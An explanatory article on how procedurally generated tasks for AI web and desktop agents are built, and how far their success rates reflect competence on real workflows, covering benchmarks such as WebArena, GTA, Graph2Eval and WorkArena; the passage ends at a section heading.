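# Procedurally generated agent tasks as a measure of competence on real workflows

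## What a generated task is and what its score is taken to show

Procedurally generated agent tasks are test problems for AI agents, written by a computer program instead of by hand. An agent is a language model that acts step by step to reach a goal, clicking and typing in a browser, operating desktop software or calling other tools. Researchers gather tasks into benchmarks, run agents on them and publish the share of tasks each agent passes. Most people who read that figure want to know whether the agent could do real work, such as handling a shop's refunds or filing a company's expense claims. They can tell this from the figure only if several further conditions hold.

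### One task from instruction to verdict

WebStep, for example, is a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built it from templates, which are task patterns with blanks. One template asks the agent to add a bag to the cart but leaves the kind of bag blank. The generator, the program that produces the tasks, fills the blank with randomly drawn conditions, such as a price of at most 300, a rating of at least 3.5, and perhaps a particular seller. The filled template is an instance, a concrete task with its own wording and right answer.

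Next the generator stocks the shop. It includes exactly one bag that meets every condition, so the task has a single solution. It can also add decoys that have the same title, price and category on the results page and differ only in details the agent sees after opening the item's own page, such as the seller or the delivery terms.

The shop is the agent's environment, meaning any website, application or machine, live or simulated, in which an agent acts. The agent reads the instruction, then might search for bags, filter by price and open a couple of candidates before putting one in the cart. After every click, a small formal model of the shop updates the shop's state and redraws the page, so the benchmark has an exact record of the run. A grader then decides whether the agent passed. Here the grader is a script that checks for the right bag and the right final action; other benchmarks use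 a language model or a person.

The success rate is the share of instances that the grader marks as passed. On WebStep, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 85.3% and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 82.7%, while three small models scored between 34% and 37%. Newer models have since replaced both of the large ones. In the run records, the Claude agent chose the right item in 91.0% of tasks and completed 93.7% of those, which gives the overall rate of 85.3%.

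Other benchmarks have the same parts. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines an environment as E = ⟨S, A, O, T⟩, where S is the set of states a site can be in, A is the set of actions open to the agent, O is what the agent can observe, and T is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Its grader is a function r of the whole sequence of actions and states. If r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the success rate over n instances is (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n.

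### Generated, written and collected tasks

A benchmark task is either generated by a program, written by a person, or collected from someone who actually had the problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 17 widely used agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are issues collected from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults in it.

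Few benchmarks get their tasks in only one way. WebArena's 812 instances come from 241 templates, but human annotators wrote the templates and chose the values that fill them, with ChatGPT available for inspiration. The benchmark also draws on collected data, since the researchers picked its four types of website after going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of browsing tasks that run across several websites, started from a generator's proposals. Eight annotators removed proposals with no meaningful purpose, and twelve more reviewed every remaining task and carried it out on the live sites. The final 420 instances reflect these twenty people's judgement as well as the generator, so a raw batch from the same generator might look rather different.

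*GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an almost fully automatic method. A program crawls a website, pairs related pages and has a language model write a question whose answer requires both. Further model calls remove faulty questions. Nobody has to write anything once the crawl exists, and the method produced 5,600 tasks from more than 50 sites.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) divides the manual process into three roles, which help place any benchmark on this scale. A designer explores the site and thinks up a task with criteria for passing it, an annotator carries out the task, and a supervisor checks the result. The paper's system gives each role to a language model. Most benchmarks labeled "synthetic" have automated some of these roles and left people in the others, so the label alone doesn't show which roles were automated.

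Language-model benchmarks usually mix items from different sources. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of them in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 33.6% took their items from a single source. Of the 445, 43.3% contained items that researchers had written by hand, 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks and 31.2% included items from a language model; the categories overlap. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most of these benchmarks do not involve agents, but agent benchmarks are built in much the same way.

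### Why people generate tasks

The obvious reason to generate tasks procedurally is to save labour. Once a generator exists, the thousandth task takes hardly more work than the tenth. Running the tasks is still expensive because an agent may need dozens of model calls for each one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run over just 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

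Generators also supply new task instances. A fixed set of questions tends to leak into training data, after which a model may reproduce memorised answers. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, guards against this by filling each of 19 templates 30 times with random values, which gives 570 test items, and by shuffling the files and databases the agent works on. The templates themselves stay the same, so a developer could still train a model on them.

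Generating tasks also lets experimenters control difficulty. In WebStep, they do this by changing the number of decoys. Huang and colleagues define difficulty by the number of pages involved, calling a task "multi-hop of order n" if the shortest path to the answer includes at least n pages with evidence the agent needs. People who write tasks by hand can also aim for a given difficulty, but they have a hard time varying it while keeping everything else the same.

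Finally, the generator should have the correct answer to each task. It does for the bag, because it placed the bag there. When a language model writes both the question and the answer, the answer is less certain to be right. Huang and colleagues had annotators check 100 GTA answers against the source pages, and 87 were correct. An agent that answered every question correctly could thus be marked wrong on about one in eight. A question can also have a checkable answer and still make little sense. One GTA task asks whether Derek Hill or Caleb Ferguson has more career strikeouts in major-league baseball. Hill is an outfielder and Ferguson a pitcher, so the question compares how many times Hill struck out with how many batters Ferguson struck out. Human raters judged the realism of 20 tasks from each of three datasets on a scale from 1 to 3. GTA scored lowest at 1.53, against 1.68 and 1.98 for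 the other two.

### What it means for a score to measure an ability

Many psychological tests aim to measure something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a postulated attribute a construct. Competence at office work is a construct in this sense. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the attribute that its users take it to measure, and it becomes the issue whenever there is no outside standard to check the score against.

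Cronbach and Meehl distinguish construct validity from some simpler kinds. A test has content validity if its items are a systematic sample from the whole range of things the tester cares about. For a shopping agent, that could mean a random draw from the requests real shoppers make. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a separate, later outcome, even if its content is irrelevant. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer has no interest in how well people handle blocks, but a block test may still pick out good workers.

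Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The same 85.3% on WebStep can therefore be good evidence of how well an agent finds items in tidy online shops and poor evidence of how well it does administrative work.

Messick also named two ways such a reading can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability. Chung and colleagues switched off Google search and travel between websites and ended every task before any critical step, so the 85.3% doesn't measure comparing two shops or paying. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the score depends on something other than the ability. This can push scores down, as when pupils who know the history do badly on a history exam because they read slowly. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues report that limits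 on the rate of requests to some WebArena sites stopped agents from finishing tasks. It can also push scores up. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some tasks are deliberately impossible and the right response is to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is open to dispute. If a job involves a lot of reading, reading speed belongs in the test. Likewise, slow or difficult websites belong in a test of whether an agent can be left to do the shopping, because they are an ordinary part of that work, even though they would be irrelevant in a test of shopping skill alone.

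### Five premises between the score and the work

The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this into a procedure. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, he treats the interpretation of a score as an argument from the score to a statement or an action, and validating it means judging how plausible that argument is. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to machine learning and write it as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and assumptions A together imply the inference I, so justifying the inference requires spelling out the assumptions.

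The claim "this agent scores 80% on generated tasks, so it can do this work" rests on six assumptions. The first is purely statistical, that 80% on the sample means about 80% on everything the generator could produce. This is easy to check because a generator can produce many tasks. With n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error around 80% is roughly 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 11 percentage points for 50 tasks and less than 2 for 1,800. Thirty fillings of one template count for less than thirty unrelated tasks, because an agent that fails on the pattern once will probably do so again. But a narrow margin only applies to performance on that generator's output, and concluding that the agent can do the work requires the other five assumptions.

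1. The tasks resemble the work. They have to match what people bring to agents in kind and in proportion, and any mismatch is a distribution gap. Messick makes the same point about tests: relevant items are not enough if they leave out important parts of the job.
2. The simulation behaves like the real thing. An imitation shop should respond as a live one would. Where a language model plays the customer, as a simulated user, it should ask and answer roughly as customers do.
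3. A pass requires doing the task. There must be no shortcut, meaning a way to pass without the ability in question, and the grader must not reject good work.
4. The score does not come from training on similar tasks. The temptation is real: the training data in *MolmoWeb* (2026), for an open web agent, include tasks that the developers generated to match the distribution of WebVoyager, an existing benchmark.
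5. Results carry over to real use. A working agent sits among permissions, colleagues and costly mistakes, and only evidence from outside the benchmark can show that its score forecasts how it does there.

Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a rough formula in which total validity is at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃, with one term each for task generation, simulation and judging. These stages nearly match the first three premises. If they lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, 42% is left. Caban offers this as a heuristic, and it should be treated only as one, because validity has no agreed unit to multiply and errors can offset each other. For example, an over-strict grader can hide the effect of a shortcut, so that the success rate is about right even though both errors remain.

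Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two steps of an inference can each have good evidence and still not combine, because the first establishes one thing and the second assumes a different thing with the same name. A benchmark result can be strong evidence of how an agent will do on new items from the same template but weak evidence of how it will do on open-ended professional work. As an example of the harm this can cause, he cites legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (made-up content) because the tools were designed to ground their answers in retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

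### Ranking agents needs less than estimating a rate

A firm choosing the better of two agents needs only a ranking, but a firm deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs to know how often it will get them wrong. Suppose an agent's true success rate at the work is p and its benchmark score is f(p). To read the score as a success rate, f(p) must equal p. To rank agents, f only has to increase with p and be the same function for all of them. If two agents score 80% and 70% on tidy simulated websites and would manage 50% and 40% on real ones, the benchmark overstates both success rates by 30 points but still ranks the agents correctly.

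There is decent evidence that rankings survive changes that distort the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. Ndzomga finds something similar for agents when using part of a benchmark to predict results on the whole. The rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from -1 to 1, stayed at 0.90 or above under every kind of shift he tried. The fit of the predicted scores (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. Both results compare one benchmark with another, or part of a benchmark with a larger part, so neither shows whether rankings hold on real work.

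The hardest requirement to meet is that f be the same for every agent. It can easily fail if one developer has trained heavily on similar tasks and another has not, or if only some agents find a shortcut. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) compares the public leaderboard with a hidden evaluation in a contest with 149 teams. The rank correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams for planning tasks and -0.13 across 13 teams for execution tasks. The 95% interval for execution was about -0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with anything from a reversed order to a moderately well preserved one. The planning scores also showed signs of saturation, which occurs when leading agents score so close together at the top that a benchmark no longer separates them. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores.

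## Generating tasks from graphs of websites and documents

The simplest way to generate web tasks is to show a language model the front page of a site and prompt it for things visitors might want to do there. The results tend to sound right, but some are impossible. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between plausible instructions, which fit the kind of site, and feasible ones, which a visitor can carry out. Deleting the first post on a Reddit forum is plausible but isn't always feasible. A model that has seen only the front page also can't generate tasks about anything deeper in the site. On a code-sharing site, for example, it will never generate a task about what Eric Bailey contributed to the byteblaze project, because his name isn't on the front page.

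A site graph represents a website as nodes, which are pages or parts of pages, and edges, which are the links or actions that lead from one to another. A generator can pick a route through the graph and have a model write a task around it. The task then has at least a route to follow, and that route can begin or end anywhere in the site. The same method works for documents, where the nodes are paragraphs, headings and tables.

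### How Graph2Eval builds a task

*Graph2Eval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks from both websites and documents. Its designers wrote the patterns that the tasks follow, and programs and language models do the rest of the generation.

For a website, a crawler first follows links and saves the structure and a screenshot of each page it reaches. Fixed rules and a language model discard low-quality links and pages with personal information. The generator then splits each page into nodes such as headings, links, forms, buttons and table cells. Formally, the graph is G = (V, E, R), where V is the set of nodes, E the set of edges and R the set of relation types an edge can have. One edge might record that clicking a link opens a certain page, and another that a button submits a certain form. In a document, an edge might connect a figure to its caption or join two passages on similar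 subjects.

The whole graph is far too big for one task, so the generator cuts out a small piece. It chooses a seed, which is an interactive element such as a search box or navigation link, and adds the pages and elements within a set number of steps from it.

Next, the generator compares the piece with a list of meta-paths, which are patterns for a route that specify types of element without naming particular ones. If the piece contains a search box, a submit button and results, it fits the pattern "search, then open a detail page". If it also contains a filter, the pattern becomes "search, filter, detail". The generator first tries patterns that involve real data, such as products or orders. If none of those fit, it uses basic patterns like clicking a link, so even a plain page yields a task.

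GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then writes the instruction from the route, the piece of graph and a screenshot. A last step scores the candidate tasks for quality and picks them one at a time, favouring tasks that differ from those already in the set. The process for document tasks is similar, but it uses templates for comparing, summarising or checking facts instead of meta-paths. Each template lists the kinds of nodes and edges it needs.

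This produced 1,319 tasks, of which 1,002 are about 16 papers and reports on machine learning and 317 are on eight websites. Two of the sites, the *Guardian* and Open Library, account for more than half of the web tasks. On average, a document task took 34.87 seconds to generate and a web task took 95.51 seconds.

The instruction for one of the generated web tasks, on the site of the magazine *WIRED*, is to "search and filter information" by clicking on "Culture" and then on an article with a given title. The agent only has to locate two pieces of text on the screen and click on them in the order given, which involves no searching or filtering. The task is a fair test of operating a browser, but it doesn't require planning.

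### How many Graph2Eval tasks can be done

To find out what the graph contributes, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 tasks with it and 1,000 without it, half on documents and half on websites. Without the graph, GPT-4o received the same processed pages and documents directly. Two annotators independently checked whether the tasks matched their source material (consistency) and whether someone could complete them with the context provided (solvability). The scores count the cases in which both annotators agreed.

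| | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| Document tasks: consistent | 74% | 95% |
| Document tasks: solvable | 73% | 93% |
| Web tasks: consistent | 62% | 78% |
| Web tasks: solvable | 60% | 72% |

The paper's headline gains are 20% for consistency and 17% for solvability, but averaging these figures gives 18.5 and 16 percentage points. The improvement is substantial either way and has a plausible explanation. Without the graph, most web tasks stayed on a single page, and those that spanned several were often unsolvable because the model had no information about how the pages connected.

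Still, more than a quarter of the web tasks made with the graph failed the solvability test. Errors in the graph may be part of the reason. The researchers checked 100 pairs of nodes by hand and found that 88% of the edges were right. Even a small error rate adds up over a route with several edges. If errors were independent, a route with three edges would be entirely right about 68% of the time (0.88³), though this estimate is rough because the 88% covers documents as well as websites.

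Reviewing a task is also a weaker test than doing it. *CAP*'s generator uses automatically written descriptions of what each site offers, and these contain mistakes too. But annotators try every CAP task on the live sites, so tasks that rely on a feature the site doesn't have are caught before they enter the benchmark.

The unsolvable tasks affect how to interpret the agents' scores. Agent S 2.5, an agent program running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did best on the 317 web tasks. The paper gives its overall success rate as 69.2%, but the rates listed for each type of task correspond to 194 passes out of 317, or 61.2%, so 69.2% looks like a misprint. If the released tasks were no more solvable than those in the comparison, even a perfect agent would pass only about 72% of them. More of the released tasks may well be solvable, because they went through a selection step.

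A simpler agent program with the same Gemini model scored 14.5%. Chen and colleagues take the gap as evidence that their tasks require reasoning, reflection and memory, since Agent S 2.5 has special modules for these. But the two programs also find things on the page differently. The simpler one puts numbered marks on a screenshot and has the model choose one. On tasks like the *WIRED* one, that difference could account for much of the gap.

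### Exploring first and writing the task afterwards

Another way to ensure a task is feasible is to do it before writing it down. In NNetNav, a language model receives a description of an imaginary user and explores a website. After every four actions, the system prompts the model to name a task that the actions so far would accomplish. If the model can't name one, the exploration ends. Otherwise the system saves the task with the recorded actions and continues, up to 40 actions. Murty and colleagues collected over 10,000 of these recordings from 20 websites, 15 of them live.

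They call the resulting instructions "feasible by definition" because each one describes something that has just happened. That is true only if the description is accurate, and the same language model does the clicking, writes the description and judges whether it fits. If the description is wrong, the recording shows that the clicks were possible, but not that the described task is.

The actions an agent takes while generating a task can include many that the task doesn't require. *AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explored a copy of Reddit and generated the task of viewing all comments on a post about a new Spider-Man image. It had searched for the post, edited it, commented on it and replied to a comment, but the task required only searching for the post and viewing its page. AutoSurfer therefore has a second agent redo each task and drop the unnecessary steps. A small model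 trained on the cleaned recordings passed 9 of 26 Reddit tasks in WebArena, compared with 3 of 26 for the same model trained on the raw ones.

Faisal and colleagues also argue that earlier explorers miss much of what a site can do because they either propose tasks from the home page or browse at random. AutoSurfer instead keeps a queue of the pages it has found and visits them level by level, opening menus as it goes, which produces something close to a site graph.

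*AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) generates tasks from tutorials written by people, such as instructions for finding a shop's return policy. The researchers searched a huge collection of web text for these tutorials, and a language model turned each one into a task with steps. An agent then followed the steps on the live site, and another model checked the outcome. This produced 10,398 recordings of successful attempts on 127 websites. On a trial set of 400 tasks, the agent succeeded 52% of the time when given the steps, compared with about 16% when given only the goal.

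All three systems were built to produce training data, which requires good recordings of an agent at work. Questions with one answer that a grader can check, which a benchmark needs, were less useful for this purpose.

### Tasks that need more than one page

Huang and colleagues object that exploring agents are expensive and keep to obvious paths. Such an agent may open one product page after another and never notice the rewards program. The crawler in their system, GTA, visits pages level by level without guidance from a language model and records the shortest known route to each page.

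A GTA task is a triple T = ⟨q, A, P\*⟩. Here q is the question, A is the answer, and P\* is a minimal path, the shortest sequence of pages in the graph that leads to the answer. Let evidence(v) be whatever on page v the agent needs for the answer. A task then requires n pages if

|{v ∈ P\* : evidence(v) ≠ ∅}| ≥ n, with n > 1.

The left side counts only the pages that supply evidence, not those the agent merely passes through.

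To produce such a task, the generator starts with one page and retrieves others with similar content. It picks one at random, gives both pages to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and asks it to write a question that can't be answered without both. A crawl of 2,000 pages contains almost two million pairs, so the generator is unlikely to run out even if only a small fraction are similar enough to use.

Suppose the first page is for the UA Blur Pro, an Under Armour football shoe that costs $110 and has a customer rating of 4.5, and the second is for the UA Spotlight Pro, which costs $130 and is rated 4.7. The question in GTA asks for the shoes' combined price and which has the higher rating. The answer is $240 and the Spotlight Pro. The path must pass through both product pages and may include the home page and a menu of shoes, but only the product pages supply evidence, so n is 2.

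The question then has to get through four checks:

1. A language model looks for two unrelated questions joined by "and", such as who is pitching for the Giants and where to find the link to the team's depth chart. The shoe question contains an "and" too, but both halves concern the same two shoes.
2. A model reads the two source pages and decides whether they support the answer.
3. A model looks for ambiguity. "When did the team last win a championship?" fails because it doesn't name the team.
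4. The pipeline confirms that the crawled graph contains a path to all the evidence.

Huang and colleagues say that an agent cannot answer a GTA question from a single page. But none of the four checks, as described, searches the rest of the site for a page that contains the whole answer. If the shop lists the price and rating of every football shoe on one page, the agent can answer from that page alone, and n is really 1.

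Other researchers have put more human work into tasks of this kind. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) introduces Parallel WebBench, where answering a question requires collecting several facts from different pages into a structured answer. A language model wrote candidate questions by expanding single-target ones, and people verified 350 of them. Another 1,329 came from older question sets.

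### GTA against a search engine and earlier task sets

A multi-page task is a poor test of browsing if a search engine can answer it directly. Huang and colleagues checked for this with a language model that ran a Google search and answered from the snippets of text in the results. It got 14% of GTA tasks right, compared with 95% of information-seeking tasks from AgentTrek and 100% of those from NNetNav.

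The 14% score is good evidence that GTA's answers rarely appear in search snippets. It doesn't measure how well a model would do if it searched and then opened the pages it found, as most people do. The high scores on the other two sets are harder to interpret. The paper's sample tasks include "Find healthy dinner ideas" and "Find event spaces in San Francisco, CA", neither of which has a reference answer. Nearly any search result would satisfy either request. These tasks make a poor benchmark, though their creators didn't design them as one.

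The researchers also measured page coverage, which is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. They calculated the share of pages one level below a site's start page that the tasks touch, since these pages roughly correspond to the site's different functions. The share was 77% to 81% for GTA, 20.2% for AgentTrek, 24.3% for NNetNav and 11.0% for WebDS, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks on the web. Each of the three comparisons uses only one website, and they don't all use the same one. Touching a page is also a weak form of coverage in a benchmark whose tasks only require finding information, since an agent can read a checkout page without placing an order.

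GTA's clearest advantage is its cost. Describing 2,000 pages and writing 100 tasks cost about $10 in total, or $0.10 per task, and most of that went on the page descriptions, which later tasks can reuse. Huang and colleagues compare this with $0.55 for AgentTrek, but AgentTrek's figure includes having an agent do the task on a live site, while GTA's covers a question, an answer and a route worked out from the crawl. Xu and colleagues report that an AgentTrek attempt costs about $0.22 and 39.9% of attempts succeed, so a successful recording costs roughly $0.55. *Explorer* (2025), another system that generates tasks by exploring, reduced the cost of a successful recording to $0.28.

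### GTA's scores and its answer key

Huang and colleagues tested two agent programs, Browser Use and AgentOccam, on GTA. Their success rates were often below 20% to 30%, while people scored 85%. The same programs reached up to 82% on the older WebVoyager benchmark. GTA questions that required two websites were even harder. Browser Use completed 12.5% of tasks that combined the Mayo Clinic's site with WebMD, and 4.2% of those that combined Drugs.com with CVS Health.

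The agents ran on GPT-4o, so their scores are little evidence of what current agents can do. The pattern of failures is more useful. In a sample of 100 failed attempts, the agent didn't reach all the pages the question required in 90 and stopped too soon in 40, with some attempts counted under both. So the tasks were hard for those agents because they required several pages.

The human score of 85% depends partly on the answer key, which was right for 87 of the 100 answers that annotators checked. Let k be the share of correct answers in the key and a the share of questions that a person or agent answers correctly. If a wrong entry in the key always rejects a right answer, and errors in the key are unrelated to errors by the person or agent, the expected score is k × a. With k = 0.87, a perfect agent would score 87%, and the human score corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.85/0.87, or about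 98%. Most of the 15 points that people lost may therefore be due to errors in the key.

This hardly matters for weak agents, because an agent that scores 20% has a true accuracy of 23%, but it matters a great deal for strong ones. Two agents with true accuracies of 95% and 99% would score about 83% and 86%, and it would take well over a thousand tasks to tell them apart reliably, even though the second makes a fifth as many mistakes as the first.

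The 87% ceiling is uncertain. With a sample of 100, its margin of error is about 7 points in either direction. Agreement among the annotators in the human evaluation was only fair, at 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Errors in the answer key can also raise an agent's score, because the grader marks a mistake as correct if the agent's model makes the same one as the model that wrote the answer.

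Some tasks are flawed because the question is less precise than the answer. One GTA task asks for the maximum single dose of diphenhydramine for adults with insomnia. The expected answer is 76 mg "as diphenhydramine citrate". The task passed the ambiguity check even though the question doesn't mention citrate, so an agent that gives the correct dose for another form of the drug could fail.

### What a path in the graph guarantees

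If the graph is accurate and the model has described the route correctly, the pages in a graph-based task could be reached when the crawler visited. This rules out tasks about pages that don't exist, a common fault when a language model invents tasks from a front page.

The guarantee is strongest on websites that the researchers built themselves. *WebFactory* (2026) generates tasks for simulated sites whose data and page links are all open to the generator, which can confirm that an answer exists before writing the question and compute the exact route to it. On a live site, the crawler has seen only some of the content, and the site keeps changing. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents a tool that gives agents access to the web, uses WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about information spread across live websites. It first removes every question whose pages had disappeared or no longer contained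 the evidence, which leaves 420. Parallel WebBench has a separate category for older records whose source is still good but whose original path is broken. Generating new tasks from a fresh crawl solves this problem, but scores from different months are then no longer strictly comparable.

A graph of this kind cannot guarantee that anyone would want the result. An edge records that a visitor can get from one page to another, but not how many visitors do so or why. The shoe question is an example. Someone shopping for football shoes might well compare two ratings, but hardly anyone needs the combined price of two different pairs, since most people will buy only one. The generator has to make both pages necessary, though, and a sum does that. This requirement makes GTA tasks hard but also pushes them towards odd questions, which fits with the low marks that human raters gave them for realism.

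Graph2Eval has a similar problem. About three in five of its web tasks are search tasks. That proportion depends on which patterns the designers wrote, which of them matched the crawled pages, and which tasks passed selection, not on any count of what visitors to the eight sites do.

Evidence that somebody wants a task done has to come from outside the graph. AgentTrek has some because someone thought each task was worth writing a tutorial for. CAP has some because annotators screened the tasks its generator proposed.

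## Generating tasks from templates and in simulated software

Templates supply some of that evidence too, because a person usually writes them with a user's request in mind. But a benchmark contains only as many kinds of task as it has templates, however many instances a program generates from each.

### Templates with values chosen by hand

Many later benchmarks copied WebArena's method. Its annotators explored the imitation websites for a few minutes, then wrote requests that took more than one or two actions and weren't too obvious. Creating an account was too obvious, for example, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a condition, as in "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one." Replacing the two site names with blanks turns this request into a template that also works for GitLab and the benchmark's shop. WebArena has 241 templates and 812 instances, or between three and four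 instances per template on average.

The number is small partly because the grader needs an expected result for every instance. If the task is to post a question asking whether one needs a car in New York, the grader finds the latest post and checks that it is in the "nyc" forum and contains the words "a car in NYC". People had to work out these details, often by doing the task themselves.

Instances of one template can differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" come from the same template, but the first means copying one code project and the second means copying every project that Facebook has on the site. GPT-4 passed every instance of only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined.

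*VisualWebArena* (2024) used the same method for tasks that involve images. Six graduate students wrote templates such as "Find me the {attribute} {item}", with a blank for the price range. One task made from this template is to find the cheapest red Toyota between $3,000 and $6,000. The benchmark has 910 tasks from 314 templates. *WebChoreArena* (2025) has 117 templates for more tedious work on WebArena's sites, such as remembering information from earlier pages. Its annotators noticed that vague instructions in WebArena often caused the grader to mark reasonable answers wrong.

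### Random values and code that checks them

A benchmark that generates hundreds of instances per template needs a grader that works for any values in the template's blanks. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) provides such graders for ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for IT support, equipment orders and other internal services. The benchmark runs on free developer copies of the actual product. Its 33 templates cover basic operations such as sorting a list, filling in a form or ordering a laptop, and yield 19,912 instances, about 600 per template.

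Each template has four pieces of code. One prepares the system, for example by creating database entries. Another checks the result, and a third cleans up afterwards. The fourth, called an oracle, is a hand-written program that carries out the task in the browser. If the oracle succeeds, that shows the task is possible, and it is stronger evidence than a path in a site graph. The oracle also helps with maintenance, because if it stops working after a ServiceNow update, that shows which task needs repair.

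People wrote WorkArena's templates, checks and oracles, but GPT-4 wrote the articles for the knowledge-base task. It wrote one for each fact on a list, and the agent has to find the article and answer a question about the fact.

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) does something similar for phones, with 116 task templates across 20 Android apps. At the start of each task, a program generates random values from a seed, a number other researchers can reuse to get the same values. One template asks for a calendar event with a given date, hour, title, description and length. The grader looks in the phone's stored data for an event with those values, so the same code can check any instance. To keep everything else constant, AndroidWorld fixes the app versions and resets the clock to the same minute in October 2023 before each task.

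Random values also make it harder for an agent to pass by replaying a recording. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, wrote a script that repeats a model's earlier successful clicks without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark where each task always starts from the same state, the script passed 71.1% of tasks and the model it copied passed 70.6%. On their own benchmark, DigiWorld, which varies the data, colours and opening screen, the script passed 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

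However, a general check has to accept every valid way of doing the task. *MAPLE* (2026), which presents a phone agent tested on AndroidWorld, notes that the benchmark's strict checks occasionally fail an agent that used a valid alternative method.

### Long tasks built from short ones

WorkArena's tasks are very simple for a person, and the instructions contain everything the agent needs to know. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) joins them into harder tasks. To set up a new employee, for instance, an agent must find the right page, create a user account, open the equipment catalogue, order a laptop and assign it to the new user. Each step is more or less an existing WorkArena task with its own oracle and check, so the researchers could combine these into an oracle and a check for the whole workflow.

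WorkArena++ presents each of its 341 workflows in two versions, for a total of 682 tasks. In the easier version, the agent gets a list of steps, such as opening the page of expense lines, filtering them by a certain code and deleting duplicates. In the harder version, the agent is told only to complete a task. It has to read a ticket on the screen, find the company's rules on expenses in the knowledge base and work out the steps from those, which is closer to how an office worker would receive the job. Fifty-two of the workflows are impossible, for example because a form lacks the field the agent is supposed to fill in, and the agent has to recognise this.

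τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, composes phone-support tasks in much the same way. Its generator has a stock of single faults, such as a phone left in flight mode. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the action that fixes it and a check that the fix worked. Combining several faults produces a harder task along with its solution and grader, provided that the faults are compatible. The fixes on the phone itself are up to a simulated user, whom the agent has to guide.

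Combining tasks into workflows gives good control over length, but it adds fewer kinds of difficulty than you would expect from the number of workflows. In Drouin and colleagues' experiments, no model ever filtered a list successfully. An agent with that weakness would fail every workflow that includes filtering.

### Deriving tasks from a database

In the benchmarks above, people decided which operations belong together. For *EntWorld*, Mo, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to infer this from the databases behind six open-source business systems, used for jobs such as managing customers, projects and IT equipment.

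The generator starts from the database schema, the description of its tables and columns. Suppose that one table lists customers and another lists sales meetings, each with a customer number. The generator then works as follows:

1. A language model describes what each table is for and picks out its key columns.
2. The program looks for links between tables. Sometimes the schema declares them. Otherwise the model guesses from column names and data types, and the program runs a query to see whether the linked tables return any matching records.
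3. From the tables and links, the system describes a workflow, such as looking up a customer's meetings.
4. The model writes a template with an instruction, blanks and a query in the database language SQL that finds the answer.
5. The program fills the blanks with values from the database and runs the query to confirm that it returns something. If the task changes data, the program tries out the change and then undoes it.

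After removing duplicates and tasks with unusable answers, Mo and colleagues had 1,756 tasks. This method automates more of the work than WorkArena's, and the answers should match the database because they come from queries.

But a working query is weak evidence of a real workflow. Two tables can return matching records just because both number their rows from 1 upwards. Even a real link shows only that the software stores two facts together, not that anyone's job involves looking them up together. It's also unclear how many of EntWorld's tasks involve changing records. The method covers creating, updating and deleting them, but the paper's conclusion lists write operations as future work. If the tasks are mostly look-ups, they leave out much of what office workers do in these systems.

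The best agent, which Mo and colleagues had trained for this software, passed 56.89% of the tasks. They also break down the results by task length, and GPT-4.1 appears to fall from 34.0% on short tasks to 2.7% on long ones. These can't be success rates within each group, because GPT-4.1 passed 47.61% overall, which is higher than its figure for any group. For the other three agents in the breakdown, the figures for short, medium and long tasks add up to the overall score, so each figure is probably the number of tasks passed in that group as a share of all tasks. Without the number of tasks in each group, the figures don't show how much length affects success.

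### Copies of real websites

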